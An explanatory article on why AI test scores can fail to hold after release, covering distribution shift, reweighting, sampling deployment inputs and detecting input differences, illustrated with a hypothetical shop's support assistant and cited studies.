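# Testing AI systems on inputs that match deployment conditions

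## Why a test score can fail to hold after release

An evaluation runs an AI system on a set of inputs and reports a score, usually the share of outputs that graders accepted. People then read that score as a forecast of, for example, how a risk model will do on a hospital's own patients or how a chatbot will do with a company's own customers. The forecast is often wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and in the real world, and traces part of it to faulty tests, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcut. But a test without such faults can also mislead if its inputs differ from the ones the system meets in use.

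### What a test score estimates

An *input*, x, is whatever the system receives for one case, such as a patient's record or a customer's message together with the conversation before it. The *right answer*, y, can be any reply that a competent reviewer would accept when the system is a language model. The *loss*, L, is the penalty for an output. At its simplest, it is 0 for a right output and 1 for a wrong one, though a team may set a higher penalty for errors that do more harm.

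The *test distribution* P is the mix of inputs, with their right answers, on which evaluators run the system. The *deployment distribution* Q is the mix that the system meets in use, over a stated period and group of users. Any difference between P and Q is *distribution shift*. The *target population* is the set of users, inputs and settings about which the evaluators want their result to hold. A system f then has two expected losses:

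Err(P) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from P

Err(Q) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from Q

If the loss is always 0 or 1, these are error rates. Language models vary their replies from run to run, so for them the expectation also averages over runs. The test questions come from P, so their average loss estimates Err(P), and the calculation doesn't involve Q.

For example, a developer tests an online shop's customer-support assistant on 1,000 questions: 800 about accounts, 150 about billing disputes, and 50 in languages other than English. The assistant gets 760, 120 and 30 of them right, for an overall score of 91%. After release, customers send a different mix of questions.

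| Kind of question | Correct | Share of test | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Billing disputes | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Other languages | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **91%** | **83.5%** |

The deployment figure assumes that the assistant has the same accuracy on each kind of question as it did in the test: 0.50 × 95% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% = 83.5%. The error rate has nearly doubled, from 9% to 16.5%, although the assistant has not changed.

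A bigger test with the same proportions of questions would not have helped. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error around 91% is a little under two points. With 100,000 questions, it would be about 0.2 points, but the score would still be 7.5 points too high for the shop's purposes.

NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they account for chance in which questions ended up in the benchmark, so some pairs of models that differ significantly on benchmark accuracy may not differ significantly on generalized accuracy. This is a useful correction to how people read leaderboards.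 However, generalized accuracy still concerns P, since a universe of questions like those in the test has roughly the test's mix, so it does not estimate Err(Q).

The size of that step depends on two things together, as the arithmetic shows. For each kind of question, take the change in its share and multiply by the error rate on it:

Err(Q) − Err(P) = (−0.30 × 5%) + (0.15 × 20%) + (0.15 × 40%) = 7.5 points

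If the assistant had scored 91% on all three kinds of question, it would have scored 91% on any mix of them. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a characteristic associated with higher or lower error, such as the kind of question here, a *prediction error modifier*. When a modifier is distributed differently in two populations, performance can differ greatly between them even if the relation between inputs and outcomes is identical in both. A different mix can also raise the score. This assistant would score 93.5% in deployment if 90% of the questions were account questions and 10% were billing disputes.

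### Covariate, label and concept shift

Inputs and right answers vary together, so their joint distribution can change in more than one way. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software that predicts how students will do on their next exercise, sorts the changes by factoring the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs, P(x), while the right answer for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. The assistant's move from 80/15/5 to 50/30/20 is covariate shift, because a question about a locked account has the same correct reply however many other customers write in Spanish. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a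 vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. Covariate shift can also occur within a category. If billing disputes in deployment are longer and angrier than those in the test, the 80% and the 83.5% may not hold.

*Label shift* is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(y), while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(x | y), stay the same. Suppose every billing dispute comes down to whether the shop owes a refund. In the test, the shop owed one in 20% of disputes. The assistant approved 40% of the valid claims and rejected 90% of the invalid ones, so its accuracy on disputes was 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 90% = 80%. Then a fault in the payment system starts charging people twice, and valid claims rise to 60% of disputes. Customers with valid claims and those with invalid ones write the same sorts of messages as before, so the assistant still handles 40% of valid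 claims and 90% of invalid claims correctly. But its accuracy on disputes falls to 0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 90% = 60%.

In this example, a message such as "I think you charged me twice" is now far more likely to come from someone with a valid claim, so P(y | x) has also changed. Covariate shift and label shift are different assumptions about what stays the same, and a correction based on the wrong assumption will give the wrong number.

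*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between an input and its right answer. The shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Customers ask the same questions as before, but the right answer to "Can I return shoes I bought three weeks ago?" changes from yes to no. The assistant and the test's answer key are both out of date, so rerunning the old test would still produce 91%.

Papers define concept shift differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses the term only when the mix of inputs stays the same, while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for any change in P(y | x) and treats "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms. The wider definition suits practice better because the correct answers and the mix of inputs often change together. When a shop changes its return policy, for example,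 the correct answers to questions about returns change, and customers will probably also ask more of those questions.

The problem is harder when the test lacks some kinds of input altogether. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard notion of concept shift is ill-defined where two distributions do not cover the same inputs. If the test contains no Portuguese, it has no relation between Portuguese questions and their answers to compare with the one in deployment. Much of what evaluators can do about shift therefore depends on *overlap*, meaning that every kind of input found in deployment has a chance of being in the test.

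### Different inputs, a different system, and people

All three kinds of shift are changes in the data, with the assistant held fixed. A test can also differ from deployment because customers use a different system from the one the evaluators ran, or because the output is useful only if people act on it.

Some well-known safety tests use inputs that differ measurably from what users type. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a large archive of chatbot conversations. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries, and a neural measure gave nearly the same result. A low similarity score is not an error rate, though. The paper also acknowledges that an adversarial benchmark could differ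 greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what real attackers type. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and according to the paper, none is known.

Differences between the tested system and the deployed one are easy to miss when the model's name stays the same. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding around the model, including its memory, its tools and its *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation). C is the context, meaning who the users are, what they are trying to do, and who oversees the result. The paper gives the example of two clinical products that have identical weights and so can't be distinguished by testing M alone.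 When a user asks about a drug interaction, one product passes on the model's first reply, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this sort in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They sent the same 401 benchmark questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, which programs use to query a model, and through the ChatGPT website. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety benchmark, the model answered 88.5% of questions correctly through the API and 85.9% on the website. With web search switched on, it scored 80.6% through the API and 84.4% on the website. Because the questions were identical, the mix of inputs cannot explain these differences, which are modest and come from one product in one week. The cited sources differed much more,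 with only about 4% of the web pages cited through both routes.

Changes to a product after release can open a gap between test and deployment conditions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced complaints about its coding assistant to three such changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, they found that the added line lowered the score on one of them by 3%. The API was unaffected, so a tester who queried only the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to reproduce the problems at first. The idle-session bug is hard to classify because it was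 a fault in the system that only an unusual kind of input could expose.

An evaluator can give billing disputes more weight in the existing results, but no reweighting can account for a system prompt that was missing from every test. Treating the system prompt and tools as part of x and calling all of this distribution shift would be consistent, but it would hide that practical difference. There is also no standard correction to apply to the score. In an experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a prompt asking for answers that users could verify raised one model to the top rating on that quality and left another model's rating unchanged.

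A test score can also fail to hold because the test left out the people who use the system. A correct support reply can still fail because the customer cannot find the menu it mentions, or left out the order number that would have changed the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which three language models, now old, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count from December 2023 in which less than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of the interaction between people and the system.

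Reweighting the test results lowered the score from 91% to 83.5%. It multiplied each result by its *importance weight*, the ratio of how common that kind of question is in deployment to how common it is in the test. Reweighting corrects only for differences in inputs. If a new system prompt lowers the live assistant's accuracy on billing disputes from 80% to 70%, its true overall accuracy is 80.5%, but the reweighted test still gives 83.5%.

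### External validity

Whether a test score holds after release is a question of *external validity*, the extent to which a result holds for people, inputs and settings outside the study. The term comes from the social and medical sciences, where the usual worry is that a trial's participants do not resemble the patients. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists four things that can differ between a study and its target: the subjects, the setting, the treatment, and the way outcomes are measured. Most of the statistical methods it reviews correct for differences in subjects and assume the other three stay the same. Reweighting an AI test corrects for differences in inputs and makes the same assumption about the rest, with the AI system as the treatment.

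How much external validity a score needs depends on the claim it is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) argues that a claim should require stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what evaluators measured. The claim that a system scored 91% on a set of 1,000 questions needs almost no evidence beyond the graded answers. The claim that it resolves nine in ten customer problems also needs evidence about the inputs it receives in deployment (Q), the live product and what customers manage to do with its replies.

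Statisticians also distinguish *generalising* a result to the population the sample came from and *transporting* it to a different population. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, illustrate this with the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin among male American doctors. Generalising means asking whether aspirin would also help eligible doctors who did not take part. Extending the result to American men who are not doctors is transporting, because they had no chance of entering the trial. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, apply the same terms to predictive models. A heart-disease model built on patients in Manchester's hospitals may generalise to all UK hospitals, but using it in general practice would mean transporting it.

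The arithmetic can be much the same in both cases, but transport requires stronger assumptions. If the support test drew on the shop's own tickets, every kind of ticket had some chance of being included, so a skewed selection can in principle be corrected. Suppose instead that a sister company wants the assistant for its insurance customers. The evaluator cannot adjust for which company the customer wrote to, because every ticket in the test went to the shop. Degtiar and Rose make this point about carrying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. The evaluator has to argue that other characteristics, such as topic and language, capture everything about the new customers that affects the error rate, which would be hard to argue for a shop and an insurer.

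A team first *defines* deployment by specifying the users, the period and the product version. It then *samples* inputs from that population and *compares* them with the test set, looking for differences that are linked to the error rate. Where the two overlap, it *corrects* the score for those differences. The corrected score still depends on the system the evaluators ran and on their graders' judgments, so the team *checks* it with real users at real sites. After release, the team *monitors* performance because conditions keep changing, for example when a shop updates its return policy.

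## Defining the deployment population and sampling its inputs

The forecast of 83.5% for the support assistant used a deployment mix of 50% account questions, 30% billing disputes and 20% questions in other languages. To get a mix like that, the shop has to decide whose questions it cares about and then sample them.

### The target statement

A *target statement* is a written description of what a score should be about, and a team should write it before collecting any inputs. Like the eligibility rules of a clinical trial, it settles who is in and who is out. It also names the configuration of the system, the outcome, the period and the unit that the score counts. The shop's could read:

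> In what share of customer conversations does the support assistant answer every request correctly under the policies in force that day? The question covers conversations in any language that customers start on the shop's website or app between 1 November 2026 and 31 January 2027. It excludes staff accounts and automated traffic. The assistant runs with the model version, system prompt and tools that the shop released on 20 October. A reviewer who can see the customer's order decides whether the assistant answered every request correctly. The main figure counts each conversation once, and a second figure counts each customer once.

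Most of these choices can change the score. If the shop wrote "in English" instead of "in any language", account questions would make up 62.5% of the mix and billing disputes 37.5%, and the same assistant would score 89.4%. That score would be accurate for the narrower group, but it would mislead anyone who wasn't told that it covered only English. The release date limits how long the result applies, because once the shop edits the system prompt, customers are no longer using the assistant that was tested.

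Teams are probably most tempted to leave the outcome vague. A reviewer with the order record can tell whether an answer was correct, but the conversation log may not show whether it solved the customer's problem.

### Conversations, users, turns and tasks

Suppose 100 customers use the assistant in one week. Ten are resellers who check on orders all day, and the other 90 each use it once, usually to ask a harder question.

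| | Customers | Conversations | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 10 | 360 | 95% |
| Other customers | 90 | 90 | 70% |

Counting by conversation, the assistant is right in 342 + 63 = 405 of 450, or 90%. Counting by customer, so that each person's success rate has equal weight, it scores 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 70% = 72.5%. If errors are independent, about 84% of the resellers, who have 36 conversations each, and 30% of the other customers get at least one wrong answer, which makes about 35% of all customers. The conversation figure suits forecasting how many cases will come back to human staff. The customer figures are better for judging how the shop treats its customers.

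Some people use ChatGPT far more than others. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The mean was 162 conversations per person, but the median was 60. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and another quarter had 193 or more.

Sampling smaller units causes the same problem. A sample of *turns* (single messages with their replies) gives a 40-turn conversation 40 times the weight of a single-turn one, so a long billing dispute counts for far more than a quick question about a password. For one paper, OpenAI sampled conversations and picked one message from each. For the public data, it sampled uniformly over messages, and OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* reports that this changed some of the reported shares.

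A *task* is whatever the user is trying to get done, which may take several conversations or only part of one. It is often the most meaningful unit and the hardest to count, because someone has to decide where each task begins and ends.

### Sources of deployment inputs

The product's own logs are usually the best source because they record what customers typed. But they come from the previous version of the product. Customers who learned that the old assistant couldn't change a delivery address will have stopped asking, and some will start again when they hear that the new one can. Privacy choices also keep some conversations out of the logs.

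Anyone can download public chat data, and the best-known collection is WildChat. Its creators offered people free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to record their conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). People who accept such an offer are not typical, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that the unusual interface skews these collections toward technical users. The latest WildChat release also stops in July 2025, and its non-toxic version omits conversations that a filter flagged as toxic, which for a support team could mean losing some of the angriest customers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found that WildChat can still substitute for private logs, though less accurately.

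A pilot gives a team real inputs to the new product, but they come from volunteers who are new to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as when they had just joined. Experience seems to affect results as well as the mix of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes an analysis in which experienced users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newcomers', after adjustment for task type, model and country. A four-week pilot may therefore understate how well the assistant will do with experienced users.

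Before a product launches, testers can use logs from a similar product, provided that the two lead people to write in similar ways, which they often don't. In its June Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation took 13 rounds in the chat app and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. In Claude Code, the coding tool, the median session contained a single human prompt, although the underlying requests were similar. A tester who used chat logs to evaluate the coding tool would cover roughly the right topics, but the conversations would typically have too many turns.

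Simulated users are language models that play the part of customers. They are cheap, available before launch, and able to cover situations missing from the logs, but their messages reflect how the model portrays customers, which may not match how real customers write. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes two checks. Domain experts rate whether each of 100 generated tasks represents what the test is meant to measure. Evaluators then compare the system's success rates with simulated and real users, separately for at least two groups, such as speakers of standard American English and speakers of another variety. They measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

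The proposal then averages the agreement across groups, weighted by their size, which could hide the failure that the separate comparison was designed to find. If agreement is 0.9 for 80% of users and 0.3 for the other 20%, the average is 0.78, which looks acceptable. Reporting each group separately is safer. The second check also needs some real users, so a team that has none cannot complete it.

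### What published usage studies measure

Usage studies report how common each kind of use is without releasing the conversations, so they can supply weights for a test but not the inputs. Anthropic's June report, for example, sorted conversations in the chat app and Cowork by purpose and by what Claude produced.

| Purpose of conversation | Explanations | Documents and reports |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 15% |
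| Work | 9% | 20% |
| Coursework | 20% | 21% |
| Personal | 25% | 6% |

An overall figure for a general assistant can poorly predict any one use of it. For example, an employer that used the first row as a forecast would expect nearly twice as many requests for explanations as work conversations contain.

Mixes also differ between products and populations. Using the same three labels for purpose, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed 55–64% of their participants' ChatGPT conversations as personal, depending on the country. Anthropic's figure for Claude was around 35% on weekdays. The studies differ in product, country and recruitment, so comparing them doesn't show which difference accounts for the gap, but a team that used one study's mix for the other's setting would be far off.

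Each study leaves out some users. The largest regular series, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), now covers messages up to September 2026. It includes only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts and omits enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. An earlier release also excluded users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts matters for safety testing because their users' requests are the ones a misuse evaluation most needs to represent.

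Anthropic's June report also links a survey to usage data. Women make up only 12% of the linked respondents, and they use Claude Code less than men do, even after adjustment for occupation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through a site for paid micro-work, so their data include few salaried office staff and no one who uses AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users and required at least 100 conversations from each. That minimum would have excluded more than half of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants.

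The categories can also be too broad. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that "practical guidance" in OpenAI's scheme covers both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. When they used an algorithm to group each country's conversations without preset categories, it separated out health questions in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. OpenAI assigns its labels with automatic classifiers, which it checked against human judgments on WildChat conversations, so the labels' accuracy on ordinary ChatGPT traffic is extrapolated from a different distribution.

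### Drawing the sample

*Uniform sampling* gives every conversation in the chosen period the same chance of selection. The sample matches the deployment mix on average, so its accuracy estimates deployment accuracy without adjustment. However, uniform sampling gives imprecise estimates for small groups. If the shop can grade 600 conversations, a uniform sample contains about 120 in other languages, and the 95% margin of error around the assistant's 60% accuracy on them is almost 9 points. If Portuguese accounts for 1% of traffic, the sample contains only about six Portuguese conversations.

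*Stratified sampling* divides the traffic into groups and draws a set number from each. The team then weights each group's accuracy by its share of deployment:

accuracy = Σ W_k a_k

variance = Σ W_k² a_k (1 − a_k) / n_k

Here W_k is the share of group k in deployment, a_k is the accuracy on it, and n_k is the number of graded conversations from it. With 200 conversations from each of the three groups, the margin for other languages falls to about 7 points, and the overall margin falls from 3.0 points to 2.6. The team must still weight each group's accuracy by W_k when computing overall accuracy. The plain average of the 600 results would be 78.3%, because other languages make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of the traffic. Teams also use stratification to draw extra cases of risky inputs.

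If the score is per customer, the team should draw customers first and then some conversations from each, so that a few resellers don't fill the sample. Anthropic similarly drew at most 20 sessions per person for its survey, and it dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions to reduce noise. That minimum may be reasonable for a study of habits, but it would remove all 90 ordinary customers from the shop's week.

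The sample also needs a time window. According to Anthropic, the personal share of Claude conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A Monday-to-Friday sample would therefore understate the average over a whole week, which is about 39%. Some peaks come once a year. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each drew on a seven-day sample, which could include or miss such a peak. The company now samples continuously.

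Recent data is better because usage changes quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of Claude.ai traffic that went to the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% (Anthropic, March 2026 edition). Over the same three months, personal use rose from 35% to 42% and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, according to The Decoder. A new feature can also change what people use a system for. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026). OpenAI also replayed old conversations through new models and found that using the most recent conversations may reduce error from changes in what people ask.

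A longer window contains more rare cases and covers more of the year. A workable compromise is to take whole weeks since the last major product change and add older data only for a known seasonal event. The shop's target period runs from November to January, so its sample from September and October will contain few questions about returning Christmas presents. The shop could take those from last winter's tickets as a separate stratum and have a reviewer update the answers to match the current return policy. Logging can also distort the sample if the system records a larger share of messages on some days than on others. OpenAI corrects for this by weighting each message so that every day has its true share of the month's traffic, a small correction with no weight above 1.5.

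### Consent, de-identification and exclusions

A sample represents only the customers who could have been included in it. Suppose 30% of the shop's customers do not let it use their conversations for testing, and the assistant scores 83.5% on the rest. Without information about the missing 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from 58.5%, if the assistant failed in all of their conversations, to 88.5%, if it succeeded in all of them. That range is too wide to be useful, and its extremes are implausible. If the team can argue that accuracy for those customers is within 10 points of everyone else's, the range narrows to between 80.5% and 86.5%. The team might base this argument on those customers' topics and languages, if the privacy terms allow the shop to count these without reading the messages. Otherwise, the team should narrow the target statement to customers who consented.

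The default setting affects how large the missing group is. OpenAI trains on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A scheme that asks people to opt in will usually include fewer people, and less typical ones.

De-identification changes the inputs. If a script deletes order numbers and addresses, the assistant has to ask for details the real customer had already given, so the test measures a different conversation. Replacing each detail with an invented one, consistently across the conversation and the order record, preserves more of the original task. Neither method works for some inputs, such as a complaint whose details would identify the customer even without a name. If the team drops these inputs, it should report how many it dropped and what kind they were.

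### When there is no earlier deployment

Before the assistant's launch, the shop could not have known that the mix would be 50/30/20, but it could have listed several plausible mixes and applied the same test results to each.

| Assumed mix | Accounts | Billing | Other languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the shop's current emails | 60% | 25% | 15% | 86% |
| A fault in the payment system | 35% | 50% | 15% | 82% |
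| Expansion into new countries | 40% | 20% | 40% | 78% |

Reporting all three is better than averaging them, because the shop has no basis for the probabilities an average would require. The table also shows that the team needs to find out what share of questions will be in other languages. If the shop requires 80% accuracy before launch and billing disputes stay at 25%, the assistant meets that standard as long as other languages make up less than about 32% of questions. The shop can look up where its customers live, and it can launch in one country first.

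If accuracy within each group holds, overall accuracy on any mix of the three will be at least that of the worst group, here 60%. This minimum doesn't cover kinds of questions that nobody anticipated, so evaluators should replace the assumed mixes with data from the first weeks of real traffic as soon as possible.

### Whether an existing benchmark fits

Many teams start from a public benchmark instead of their own inputs, but the benchmark probably doesn't match their use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that benchmark creators often reused existing tasks without adjusting them to represent what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

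A benchmark's name is also an unreliable guide to its content. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that some correlated more strongly with benchmarks of similar design, such as the same scoring format, than with benchmarks on the same concept. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a search tool that takes a plain-language description of a use and retrieves matching items from more than 20 benchmarks. A search for "Writing Programming Functions" returned mostly Python, which would be a warning to a company that writes Java. Ten specialists judged the retrieved items relevant across a range of uses. This supports using the tool to find gaps in coverage, but it is not evidence that a benchmark with good coverage will predict performance.

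A benchmark's validity can also depend on the region where a system is deployed. *Uplifting Human Decision Making in AI Evaluation by Automating Benchmark Validity Analysis* describes a pipeline in which language models assess a benchmark for a stated use and population, on six dimensions of validity that cover both its inputs and its outputs. The researchers checked the pipeline against human experts and applied it to 24 combinations of benchmark, use and population in five regions. They found systematic patterns in how different ways of porting a benchmark to a new region affect its validity. For example, a set of American shopping questions translated into Portuguese may still have answers that assume American consumer law.

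All of these methods inspect content. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose testing *predictive validity* instead, meaning how well the ranking of systems on a benchmark matches their ranking on cases outside it. They cite a competition for AI agents in industrial maintenance that had a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. On planning tasks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 across 20 teams, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones. On execution tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range ran from −0.64 to 0.45, and they treat that result as only suggestive. Because the hidden evaluation was also a test, neither correlation directly measures how well the leaderboard predicts performance in deployment.

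The shop could run a small version by grading several candidate models on both the public benchmark and a few hundred of its own sampled conversations. With only four or five models, the two rankings could easily agree by chance. The graded conversations would still be useful because they directly estimate each model's accuracy on the shop's own traffic.

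## Finding how test and deployment inputs differ, and whether it matters

The shop can now compare the 1,000 questions in its test with a sample of what customers ask. This takes little work because the shop doesn't have to grade any of the sampled conversations first. The comparison shows where the inputs differ, but not whether the assistant does worse as a result.

### Comparing the inputs

The team starts with characteristics it can already name, such as topic, language, length and whether the customer wrote from the app or the website. For each one, it tabulates the share or average in both sets and computes a *standardised difference*, which is the gap divided by the typical spread:

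d = (mean in deployment − mean in test) / √[ (variance in test + variance in deployment) / 2 ]

For a yes-or-no characteristic, the mean is its share p and the variance is p(1 − p).

| Characteristic | Test | Deployment | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account question | 80% | 50% | −0.66 |
| Billing dispute | 15% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Other language | 5% | 20% | 0.47 |
| Sent from the app | 30% | 70% | 0.87 |

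Medical statisticians often look more closely at any standardised difference larger than 0.1 in either direction. Large samples can make a trivial gap statistically significant, but they don't inflate its standardised difference. With 100,000 questions in each set, a rise in app use from 30% to 31% would be highly significant, but its standardised difference would be only 0.02.

Two sets of inputs can have the same average and still differ. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one set is half −2 and half +2, while the other contains only −1 and +1. Both average zero, but half of the first set lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and none of the second does. The paper's method divides each feature and the model's predictions into ten bins. The shop could also compare message lengths in bins, in case its test has mostly medium-length messages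 while its customers send very short and very long ones.

Checking one characteristic at a time also misses combinations. The test might have the right share of billing disputes and the right share of Spanish messages, but no billing disputes in Spanish. A *domain classifier*, a model trained to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, can detect this. The team labels each input by its source, trains the classifier on half of the inputs and measures its *balanced accuracy* on the other half. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on test inputs and its accuracy on deployment inputs, so guessing gives 50% and complete separation gives 100%.

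A classifier that used only the three kinds of question in the shop's data could reach 65% accuracy at best. It would label every account question "test", which is right for 80% of test inputs, and everything else "deployment", which is right for 50% of deployment inputs. Adding more features will raise the accuracy, sometimes because of irrelevant differences. For example, the shop may have replaced real names with invented ones in only one of the two sets. The team should therefore check which features the classifier relies on, and keep all of a customer's conversations in the same half so that the classifier can't score well by memorising individual resellers.

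In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. To check which features differed, they used a domain classifier, which is trained to tell the two groups apart. Age was its most important feature, as it should have been, because the training group was selected by age.

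### Deployment inputs with no counterpart in the test

A domain classifier also gives each input a score s(x), its estimated probability of coming from deployment. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier is accurate, then

s(x) = q(x) / [ p(x) + q(x) ]

where p(x) and q(x) are how common the input is in the test and in deployment. Questions in other languages score 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.8. A score of 0.9 means that an input is nine times as common in deployment as in the test, and a score near 1 means that the test has almost nothing like it.

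Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, used these scores to check overlap in data from 207 sites that measure the exchange of carbon and water between land and air. Before comparing a model's errors at old and new sites, they dropped new-site data that scored 0.9 or more and old-site data that scored 0.1 or less. The cutoff is a judgment call. Whichever one the shop picks, it should report what share of its traffic falls outside, read those conversations and list their topics.

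This check can miss rare inputs. Suppose the test has questions in Spanish and French but none in Portuguese. If only about six of 600 sampled conversations are in Portuguese, the classifier has too few to learn from and may treat them like the Spanish ones. A table of languages would show the gap. The team can also find the most similar test question for each sampled conversation and read the conversations with the poorest matches.

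What a team can do about a gap depends on whether the data has too few of some inputs or none at all. In the employment experiment, the model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate in the general population, and training on more people of all ages raised that to 73%. When Cai and colleagues included older people but over-represented young ones, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. These results are about training, but the same limit applies to evaluation. If a test set has 50 Spanish and French questions and none in Portuguese, an evaluator can give those 50 more weight but still can't measure performance in Portuguese.

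### What embeddings and topic clusters catch and miss

Free text has no columns to tabulate, but a model can convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The team can train the domain classifier on embeddings, or group similar ones into topic clusters and compare each cluster's share of the test with its share of deployment. This can reveal subjects that nobody thought to tabulate, such as a surge in complaints about one courier. Embeddings usually also reflect language and tone.

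Embeddings are much less reliable at capturing small details that decide the right answer. "I bought these shoes 13 days ago" and "I bought these shoes 15 days ago" will have nearly identical embeddings, but under a 14-day return policy only the first customer can return them. Facts outside the message, such as the customer's order history, don't appear in its embedding. Grouping messages into clusters loses more detail, because it treats all the messages in a cluster as the same.

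An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that features can look similar across old and new data even when their relation to the right answer has changed. They compared two models that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One was a standard model, and the other used DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that make old and new images hard to tell apart. The DANN model lost less accuracy than the standard model from changes in the mix of features, but much more from changes in how those features relate to the right answer. Overall, it did no better on the new images.

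The problem is probably milder for the shop, because ordinary text embeddings aren't designed to remove differences between test and deployment inputs, as DANN is. But a domain classifier that scores 50% on embeddings shows only that the embeddings are alike, not that the inputs are. If the embeddings leave out a relevant detail, a change in that detail can later look like a change in the right answers.

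### Why a detectable shift may be harmless and a harmful one invisible

App use has the largest standardised difference in the shop's table. If the assistant does equally well on app and website questions of every kind, this shift does not lower its accuracy, even though it would help a domain classifier a lot. The team should therefore look up test accuracy for each characteristic that has shifted.

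Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, ask a domain expert to decide in advance how large a subgroup and how large a loss of performance would matter. Without such thresholds, people get so many alarms about negligible shifts that they stop responding. The thresholds apply to subgroups because averages can hide serious harm. A model that predicts hospital readmissions might be 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, yet be much less accurate for one group of patients at the second.

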